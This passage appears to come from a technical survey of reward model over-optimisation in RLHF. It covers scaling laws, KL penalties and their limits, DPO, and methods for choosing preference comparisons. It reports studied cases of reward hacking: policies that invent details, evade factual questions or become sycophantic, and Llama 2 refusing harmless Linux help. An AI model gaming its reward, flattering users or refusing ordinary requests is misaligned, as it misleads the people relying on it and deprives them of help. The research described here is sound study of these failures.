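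The gold reward never falls in this example, because every extra point of score adds 0.8 points of quality. Independent noise of this kind therefore explains why the proxy overstates progress, but not why the gold reward peaks and declines.

### When errors overtake quality

A decline needs errors that are related to quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

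$$r(x,y) = \alpha\, q(x,y) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is true quality, $s$ is a feature that the preference data rewarded but that has no fixed tie to quality, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality. Under the tilt formula, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by

$$e^{\alpha q/\beta} \cdot e^{(1-\alpha) s/\beta}$$

Lowering the KL coefficient $\beta$ strengthens both factors, so a developer cannot optimise harder for quality alone. If $q$ and $s$ are independent among the starting policy's answers, the second factor does not reduce quality. If the highest values of $s$ occur in bad answers, the second factor eventually outweighs the first as $\beta$ falls.

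Suppose the score is half quality and half confident tone, so $\alpha = 0.5$. The starting policy's answers are 70% ordinary (quality 0, tone 0), 29.9% good (quality 1, tone 1) and 0.1% bluffs (quality −1, tone 5). Ordinary answers score 0, good answers score 1 and bluffs score 2.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Average score | Average quality | Share of bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1% |
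| 1 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 1.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 6.76 | 1.99 | −0.97 | 99% |

Score and quality have a correlation of 0.98 among the starting answers, so an ordinary accuracy test would reveal almost nothing wrong. Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from ordinary answers to good ones, and quality rises. But as $\beta$ falls, the weight on bluffs grows as $e^{2/\beta}$ and the weight on good answers only as $e^{1/\beta}$, so bluffs eventually receive most of the probability, however rare they were at the start.

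Regressional Goodhart is the loss from independent noise, and extremal Goodhart is the failure at extreme scores. Gao and colleagues illustrate the extremal form with answer length, which a policy can increase beyond the range in which longer answers were better.

### The curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

In the gold-model experiment from the first section, Gao and colleagues wrote the policy's distance from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and set the starting gold reward to 0. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

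$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it cannot be right at the very start of training.

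Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the gold reward followed the formula's prediction. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, though it rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

The value of $b$ fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the proxy's number of parameters increased. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for proxies of every size, so a larger proxy gave about the same early gains, but its losses came later and more gently. Gao and colleagues interpret $b$ as mostly the loss from extremal errors, and the shortfall of $a$ below the proxy's own slope as the loss from noise. This interpretation fits the two mechanisms above, but they did not test it separately.

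They also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. This is weak evidence that larger policies do not exploit a reward model faster, because the comparison covers only two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, and they trained without one in their other runs. PPO itself limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. That limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on the total distance moved, though they do not know why.

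These curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the proxy used to pick the best response had 12 million. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

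The experiment also cannot detect labels that fail to reflect what people want, such as when raters choose an answer that only looks right, because the gold model both labels the training pairs and judges the result. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes a design from Anthropic that starts from human preference data. The researchers split the data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. This design can detect errors peculiar to one half of the data, but not mistakes that raters made throughout, since both models would learn them.

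### How much optimisation the labels can support

More comparisons raised the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but $a$ and $b$ followed no clean pattern as the dataset grew. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied a law for this. Without its constants, the ceiling on gold-reward gains from the first section grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL divergence.

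The law combines the ceiling from labels, which the first section explained, with a ceiling from KL divergence, which has a short proof. A policy that knows nothing about the gold rewards picks a response whose reward is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A standard inequality then limits the average gain of any policy within KL divergence $K$ of that one. For every positive number $t$,

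$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Both ceilings apply to every policy, so the lower one binds.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about $\sqrt 2$ of the ceiling when $K$ and $M$ are large. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair once, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a full ranking. For each prompt, the policy randomly samples about $e^K$ of the ranked responses that suit it and returns the best one. The result also holds with noisy Bradley–Terry labels when responses are ranked by how often they win.

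Under the law, the KL budget should be roughly $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Doubling $M$ therefore supports only about 0.7 nats more. If 1% of responses suit a prompt, the label ceiling corresponds to 2.6 nats with 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of chatbot votes and drew 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They formed 300 pairs per prompt, labelled them with the gold model, and trained proxies of three sizes on between 600 and 300,000 of the labelled pairs. They then applied best-of-n with each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any n.

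For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$, 80.3% for one in $\sqrt M$, and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Reweighting the samples by the tilt formula instead of using best-of-n gave similar results. Random labelling errors, which flipped about a third of the labels, made the fit slightly worse.

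The experiment gives strong evidence that returns to more labels diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The curves in $\log M$ and $\sqrt{\log M}$ have almost the same shape over this range, and they could be distinguished statistically only for the two larger proxies. Each fit also had a free starting level and slope, so the test covers the curve's shape but not the height that the theory predicts. Because Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, they did not show whether more pairs on the same prompts would help as much.

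The theory also explains why gold reward levels off at a ceiling, but not why it can then fall. Its proxy gives each response the average gold reward that the labels imply, so the expected proxy reward equals the expected gold reward. A real reward model extrapolates from its training pairs more confidently than they justify, so gold reward can drop below the ceiling.

The rule in nats does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, which uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. This is partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The runs in the next experiment ended 112 to 261 nats from their starting points.

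### Proxy gains without gold gains

*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, from October 2026, measures how much of a policy's improvement is real. It puts proxy and gold rewards on one scale, so that rent is the gap between them in standard deviations. The capture index then compares the two gains since the start of training:

$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

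An index of 0 means that the gold reward has risen as much as the proxy reward. At 1, the gold reward has not risen at all, and above 1 it has fallen below its starting level.

The researchers trained two policies, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, against each of two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They chose proxies with the same accuracy on held-out pairs, 79.8%, and ran each of the four combinations of policy and proxy three times for 600 steps. The gold reward was the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

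After 600 steps, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. This fraction depends on training length. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600, because the gold reward stopped improving around step 370 while the proxy reward kept rising.

The gold reward levelled off, falling at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak to its final level. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* attributes this to the KL penalty, which limited how far the policies could drift. In an exploratory run with a penalty five times weaker, the drop was 0.067, against at most 0.007 in two runs with stronger penalties, but the runs are few and the differences small. Gao and colleagues saw clear declines, but they used no explicit penalty and many of their proxies were much smaller. Either difference could explain why their results diverged.

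To find where the rent came from, the researchers deleted one feature at a time from the answers and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen proxy, but at most 4% with the Llama proxy. The formatting rent appeared during reinforcement learning but not in best-of-n selection from the starting policy, so a developer who tested a reward model only by best-of-n would have missed it.

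Longer answers were associated with 14% to 30% of the rent. The share was largest for the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy, whose answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. The shares for length and deletions overlap, and together they account for at most about half of the rent.

Training the proxy on more comparisons helped a lot. With best-of-n at n = 64, the capture index averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Whether the proxy and the policy came from the same model family mattered much less. A proxy scored its own family's answers about 0.1 standard deviations higher before optimisation, and optimisation did not widen this gap.

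### Missed differences and wrongly rewarded ones

A reward model can fail in two ways when people prefer one response to another. It can give both responses about the same score, or it can score the worse response higher. Both failures produce rent, but only the second pushes the policy to change.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested this with two sets of questions. The first was about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other things, which an honest policy would admit it cannot verify. The second had 300 factual questions, sometimes with a note that the user suspected a particular wrong answer. The last column of the table shows how many percentage points more often the policy gave the wrong answer after the user suggested it, counting only replies that committed to the right or the wrong answer.

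| Policy | Proxy used in training | Capture index | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that do not exist | Shift towards the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (starting policy) | – | 10% | 83% | 57 points |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 0.41 | 10% | 97% | 49 points |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 0.43 | 67% | 17% | 52 points |
| Llama | None (starting policy) | – | 21% | 95% | 64 points |
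| Llama | Qwen-based | 0.61 | 10% | 100% | 67 points |
| Llama | Llama-based | 0.66 | 98% | 30% | 60 points |

Neither proxy could check facts. In the starting policies' answers, the Qwen-based proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, while the gold reward scored them 0.80 to 1.12 below it. Policies trained against the Qwen-based proxy invented details almost every time. Policies trained against the Llama-based proxy learned to avoid the question, typically by explaining how to look the answer up. That made them invent less, but the Llama policy also almost entirely stopped answering ordinary factual questions.

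Sycophancy, by contrast, stayed within 9 points of its starting level in all four combinations, although the last figure in the table is uncertain because that policy gave so few answers. Answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as other answers under both proxies, and the covariance rule predicts little change in a feature unrelated to the score. The gold reward for these answers was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower, and the proxies overrated them more than almost anything else the researchers measured. UltraFeedback, the source of the training prompts, contains few questions with false premises or without an answer, but that alone does not explain the difference, because training on the same prompts changed how often policies invented details.

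Both results match the examples in the previous section, where a flaw the reward model wrongly rewarded spread to nearly every answer, and a flaw it missed stayed as common as before unless it accompanied something the model rewarded.

The two proxies also help answer the first section's question of whether reward models with equal error rates are equally robust. Their accuracy was identical, and each policy ended with a similar capture index under both, so in that narrow sense they were equally robust. But one proxy produced policies that made things up and the other produced policies that would not answer, so equal accuracy was a poor guide to which behaviour a developer would get, or to how to fix it. A length penalty and a combination of two proxies, neither aimed at the specific fault, both lowered the quality of the answers.

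Scores measured before training can also be misleading here. On the Llama policy's starting answers, the Llama-based proxy scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet the trained policy invented fewer details. Comparing only invention and admitted ignorance leaves out a third option, evasion.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* conjectures that sycophancy would grow if a reward model favoured agreement. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 offers suggestive evidence for this. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the primary rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in trials preferred the new model. Expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. It withdrew the update three days after release. The update was not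 a controlled experiment, and OpenAI did not isolate the cause.

### When a KL penalty cannot contain the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Such a model occasionally gives a response a score that is far too high.

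Suppose the chance that a response's score exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$ for any $x$ above 1. Scores then average 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.87. About one response in a trillion scores above 10,000, and those average 15,000. A policy that gives such a response one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the original policy. That is about a tenth of the divergence from sampling two responses and choosing the higher-scoring one. With normally distributed scores of the same spread, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of 150 nats.

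Moving the threshold further out makes the KL divergence arbitrarily small and the average score arbitrarily high. True quality barely changes, because 999 answers in 1,000 are unchanged. In the tilt formula, the normalising sum $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$, so no best policy exists. The same argument works for a language model that writes one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text.

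If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the tilt acts on quality and error separately, and average quality instead grows without limit as $\beta$ falls, provided quality has no upper limit. Independence is essential. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average 0 at every level of quality, but are large only for responses of middling quality. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses, so selecting for them does not raise average quality.

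Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 Llama 2 Chat responses were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random text. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random text had heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token strings that the larger model would score highly. A policy using the best string 1% of the time would have gained about 0.02 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13 nats, so the string was useless for exploiting the KL penalty.

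These tests measured the scores, not the errors, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Even a heavy-tailed reward model might cause no trouble in practice, because a training run cannot learn from a response that appears once in a trillion samples unless it first learns to produce similar ones. The theorems show that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, but they don't show that training would find them.

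The result about dependence may be more relevant, because Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which cannot happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors and quality are related, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad, as with the bluffs above. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Limiting the reward's range would rule out heavy tails, but it can introduce another error if the true stakes have no such limit, as in stock trading.

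### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so no proxy score is available to exploit. Solving the tilt formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. DPO substitutes the rest into that loss and trains the policy directly, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

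In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of $\beta$ each. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

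Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length predicted the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, and better when the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on simple features, much as a small reward model learns length before factual errors. Correcting for length changed which policies did best but did not prevent the decline.

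A similar pattern appears in released models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* found that the share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points at the DPO stage in three open model series, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The share stayed flat in the final stage, which used verifiable rewards.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs and the quality of the policy.

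Part of the cause is that the loss leaves most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the starting policy gives the first two equally often. The data contain one vote for the first over the second, one vote for the second over the first, and no comparisons involving the third. The loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first two responses equal probability, whether it gives each of them half the time or almost always gives the third. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data, while the probability of both labelled sequences fell.

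## Collecting the comparisons that decide between policies

A developer fits a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then uses it to train a policy. Predicting preferences accurately does not guarantee that the reward model will train a good policy. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how the world will respond to its actions and uses those predictions to plan. There too, an agent can get better at predicting without getting better at its task.

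In RLHF, developers tune the reward model, the policy and the final tests separately, and often assume that progress on one carries over to the others. Lambert and Calandra blame this assumption for several familiar faults. For example, the chat version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. In their view, reward models give too high a score to phrases that do not help the user, such as safety warnings, and training then makes the policy use those phrases more often. They support this argument with examples rather than a controlled experiment.

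If the goal is a good policy, a developer with few labels should focus them and the reward model's capacity on the differences that determine which policy is better, rather than trying to make the model equally accurate everywhere.

### How a model fitted to everything can pick the worse option

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small proof showing how accuracy on irrelevant details can lead to a bad decision. The paper studies agents that write machine-learning programs and must guess which of two programs will score higher before running either. The problem has the same structure as reward modelling, although it doesn't involve human preferences.

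In the proof, running a program produces one bit that records success and $d$ further bits that record progress and have no effect on success. The model has very little capacity, so it describes all of a program's bits with one rate. If the program succeeds with probability $q$ and each progress bit is 1 with probability $m$, the rate that best fits all the bits is their average:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q + d\,m}{1 + d}$$

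Suppose program A succeeds 80% of the time and its progress bits are 1 only 10% of the time, while program B succeeds 30% of the time and its progress bits are 1 90% of the time. With 10 progress bits, the best fit is 0.16 for A and 0.85 for B, so the model always picks B, which succeeds 50 percentage points less often. When fitted to the success bit alone, the same model learns 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B and always picks A. Even one progress bit causes the mistake, because the fitted rates are then 0.45 for A and 0.60 for B.

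This result depends on the model's limited capacity. A model with separate rates for success and progress would learn both and pick A. A reward model that has room for length but not for factual errors is similarly limited. The pairs that have no bearing on which policy is better correspond to the progress bits.

Lee and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs from an existing dataset that records which program in each pair scored higher when run. The model picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models acting as judges. Most of this gain probably comes from training on real outcomes, which the judges did not have, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much the direct target helped.

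*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (Walsh, 2026) gives an exact rule for what a limited system can ignore when it makes a single decision. It can treat two situations as the same, without losing anything, if the same action is best in both. Walsh's example is an agent that is 90% confident in a belief and can act on it, check it or do nothing. If the belief comes from a reliable source, acting is worth 0.50 and checking 0.35. If the source is fragile, acting is worth −0.10 and checking is still worth 0.35. An agent that remembers only its confidence must do the same thing in both cases. If they are equally common, its best choice is to check, which loses 0.15 whenever the source was reliable. If mistakes did little enough harm that acting was best either way, the agent could forget the source without losing anything. A distinction that is safe to ignore now may therefore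 matter if the stakes change.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the most fully developed method for choosing questions this way. The method is designed for settings where the agent can practise easily but answers from a human expert are hard to get. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions, updated with the answers so far, and repeats four steps.

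1. It draws several reward functions from its beliefs and trains a policy for each. These are the candidates, the policies that might plausibly be best.
2. It finds the two candidates whose difference in return (total expected reward) is most uncertain.
3. From the questions it could ask, it picks the one whose answer should most reduce that uncertainty.
4. It asks the question and updates its beliefs.

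When the questions run out, the agent trains a final policy on its average estimate of the reward.

The second and third steps need only a short calculation. A policy's return is the sum, over all situations $s$, of how often the policy visits $s$, written $f_\pi(s)$, times the reward there. If the agent's beliefs about different situations are independent, the uncertainty about the gap between two policies is

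$$\mathrm{Var}\left[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\right] = \sum_s \left(f_{\pi_1}(s) - f_{\pi_2}(s)\right)^2\, \mathrm{Var}\left[r(s)\right]$$

A situation that both policies visit equally often drops out, however little the agent knows about its reward.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person. It can take only four steps on a grid with walls, a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, but the robot does not know which foods the person likes. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but the robot picks up the apple on one and the corn on the other.

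Suppose the robot's uncertainty about each food has a variance of 1. The gap between the routes then has a variance of 2, with 1 from the apple and 1 from the corn. Asking the person to rate the cherry or the pear leaves this variance at 2. Asking about the apple lowers it to 1, and asking about the corn as well lowers it to 0. The robot finds the best route with two questions, while a robot learning the whole reward function would ask about all four foods. If the robot could ask for comparisons, a single reliable answer to "apple or corn?" would be enough.

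Lindner and colleagues chose to reduce uncertainty about the difference in return between policies rather than about which policy is best. When two policies are almost equally good, it hardly matters which one is better, so there is little point in asking questions to find out.

The experiments tested the method on simulated robots, with a program answering the questions from a hidden reward function. In one task, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table shows how far each trained policy fell short of one trained on the true reward, after 20 questions.

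| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Questions that reveal most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Questions chosen to reveal the most about the reward function did slightly worse than random ones, because they covered the whole corridor, including parts that didn't affect the next improvement in the policy. Lindner and colleagues' method asked first about the area near the start, then about areas farther along as the robot progressed. Its policies were much better, though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

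The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. In a simple driving simulator, the method did only slightly better than asking the questions that reveal most about the reward. It learned faster on average across eight standard movement tasks, with a neural network as the reward model and 1,400 comparisons. It was clearly ahead on some of these tasks, such as a hopping robot, but did worse than random questions on a few, including a running task. It also needs more computing. Each movement task took about 80 hours, compared with 20 for the simpler methods, because the agent trained three extra candidate policies.

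### Choosing comparisons for a language model

Training several complete language models to decide which question to ask next would cost far more than most labels. Language-model developers therefore use cheaper rules. The original RLHF system of 2017 trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls this only a crude approximation to choosing the best question.

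Later methods estimate uncertainty more carefully. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) chooses which responses to compare using upper and lower bounds on the chance that one beats the other. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee, adapted to each problem, on the number of labels needed, and a simple rule that picks uncertain pairs one after another. These methods aim to learn a good reward model from fewer labels, which Liu and colleagues say is the usual goal of choosing comparisons actively. They add that developers could also choose which annotators to ask.

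None of these aims directly at a better policy. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) plotted the behaviour that standard methods chose to ask about in a simple navigation task, and found that the agent's current policy rarely did any of it. The answers therefore improved the reward model in regions the agent rarely visited. This may explain why earlier researchers found that elaborate ways of choosing questions often did little better than random choice.

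They fixed this by picking questions at random from the agent's most recent attempts, usually the last ten. Combined with two changes to how the agent and the reward model used their data, this beat two leading methods on all six simulated walking and running tasks. Choosing recent behaviour helped even without the other two changes. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of the questions from the agent's whole history to encourage exploration. A program answered the questions in these experiments too.

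Language-model developers partly avoid this problem, since they usually collect comparisons from the policy they are about to train. But those comparisons go out of date as training changes the policy.

Even drawing both responses from the current policy may not be ideal. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, point out a mismatch within the Bradley–Terry loss. Let $\Delta r$ be the model's score gap for a pair, $\Delta r^*$ the true gap, and $F$ the Bradley–Terry curve that converts a gap into a win rate. Improving the policy calls for correcting the error $\Delta r^* - \Delta r$. The loss instead responds to the error in the win rate, which for small errors is

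$$F(\Delta r^*) - F(\Delta r) \approx F'(\Delta r)\,(\Delta r^* - \Delta r), \qquad F'(\Delta r) = \frac{1}{2(1 + \cosh \Delta r)}$$

The curve flattens at large reward gaps, so an error on a pair with a gap of 3 counts only 18% as much as the same error on an evenly matched pair. Feng and colleagues cancel this effect in theory by drawing each pair in proportion to $1 + \cosh \Delta r$ times its usual probability, where $\Delta r$ is the gap. Relative to evenly matched pairs, pairs with a gap of 3 then appear 5.5 times as often as they otherwise would.

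The practical version is simpler. For half the comparisons, the current policy writes both responses. For the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from its starting point, and the other from a version pulled back towards it.

They tested this with direct preference optimisation on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in its second round of training. Their policy reached the other methods' final reward about halfway through, which would save around 40% of the labels and computing. It ended with a higher reward than plain sampling (−9.80 against −10.16) and a lower KL divergence (25 nats against 35). When they started from a policy that had already overfitted to old data, their method again ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence.

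An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied all the labels by the Bradley–Terry rule and also judged the results. The pairs whose winner a reward model is least certain about are often hard for people to judge too, and Lin and colleagues got better policies when they discarded the pairs with the smallest score gaps. A method that seeks out uncertain pairs may therefore collect many unreliable labels, so its savings could be smaller with human raters.

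### Relabelling the policy's own answers in rounds

A simple way to keep the comparisons relevant as the policy changes is iterated RLHF, in which the developer trains a policy, collects new comparisons between its answers, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. Anthropic adopted this in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable at high scores, where they had little data. Lambert and Calandra describe a similar loop for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI retrained reward models on user data to reduce evasive and long-winded answers.

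Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps.

Over-optimisation shrank with each round, as the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed and the best gold reward rose. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward collapsed below its starting level once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, although the distributions of proxy and gold scores still drifted apart.

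Two of the developer's choices made a large difference. The first was what to do with old labels. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest round, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave lower gold rewards. Pooling gives the reward model up to four times as much data, which probably explains some of its advantage. But with the same number of labels, training on the latest round alone still did much better than the first round, which suggests that it also matters which policy's answers people compare. A test that collected all the labels on the starting policy's answers would separate the two effects more cleanly.

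Averaging the reward models from different rounds, instead of pooling their data, did no better than using only the latest model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, combining their scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

The choice of starting policy in each round also mattered. Restarting from the original policy every time was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it did not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with better reward models, and its average gold reward stayed at or below 0 in rounds three and four. This was partly because the policy's answers had by then become less varied and gave it little to learn from. Starting from a mixture of old and new policies led to steady improvement, but after four rounds it had not caught up with restarting from the original.

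Real feedback has risks that feedback from a gold model does not. The sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests that feedback on a deployed policy can introduce errors as well as correct them.

### Using the policy's internal states

Retraining a reward model at every step would take too much computation, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update only a small part of it. As the policy writes an answer, it computes lists of numbers for each token, called hidden states. Huang and colleagues found that these reflect human preferences, since answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, and the difference grew in the later layers.

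One method adds a small module to the reward model that takes the policy's hidden states as input along with the answer. After each policy update, the reward model scores several answers to the same prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the winner and loser of a new comparison. Only the new module and the final scoring layer are trained on that pair. An extra loss term spreads out the scores of answers to the same prompt, since they tend to become almost equal late in training and give the policy little to learn from.

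The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy trained with the RLOO algorithm. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and is corrected for length.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.9% |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% |
| Hidden states added, but no updates | 24.4% |
| Random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
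| Full method | 34.5% |

The full method also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.3% to 78.6%. The noise result suggests that the hidden states carry useful information.

However, the method collects no new human judgments. The reward model picks the winner of every pair itself, so if it scores confidently invented answers above honest uncertainty, each update can strengthen that preference. The method may help the reward model apply what it has already learned to the policy's changing answers, but only outside judgments can reveal its errors. Huang and colleagues did not track a gold reward during training, and the higher rewards they report come from the updated reward model, so their results are better evidence of stronger policies than of less over-optimisation.

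### Policies that nobody considered

Lindner and colleagues' method can only produce useful questions about its candidate policies. They assume that the candidates include one of the best policies. With few candidates, or a reward model that cannot represent some feature, training may find a policy unlike any of the candidates. The policies that learned to avoid factual questions, described in the previous section, are an example.

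Updating the candidates helps. In the corridor task, the swimming robot ended up about three times as far from the best policy with a single set of candidates as with a set updated 20 times. Iterated RLHF goes further because each round's comparisons come from a policy that training found, along with any unexpected trick it learned. But the developer sees the trick only after the policy has learned it, and the next round can produce a new one. Wolf and colleagues' result on starting points is relevant because a developer who goes back to the original policy can discard the trick and keep the labels that exposed it.

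### Reward models that suit only one policy

A reward model that captures only what matters for one policy may be useless for another. If someone removes a wall from the food grid so that the robot can reach the pear, the two answers it received about apples and corn don't show whether the pear is worth collecting. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. They suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead.

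The same thing can happen within a single training run, because the policy changes as it trains. Early in training, Hu and colleagues' learned reward sometimes trained robots faster than the true reward did, which they attribute to guidance suited to the current policy. But in their main experiments, progress stalled once they stopped asking for new comparisons.

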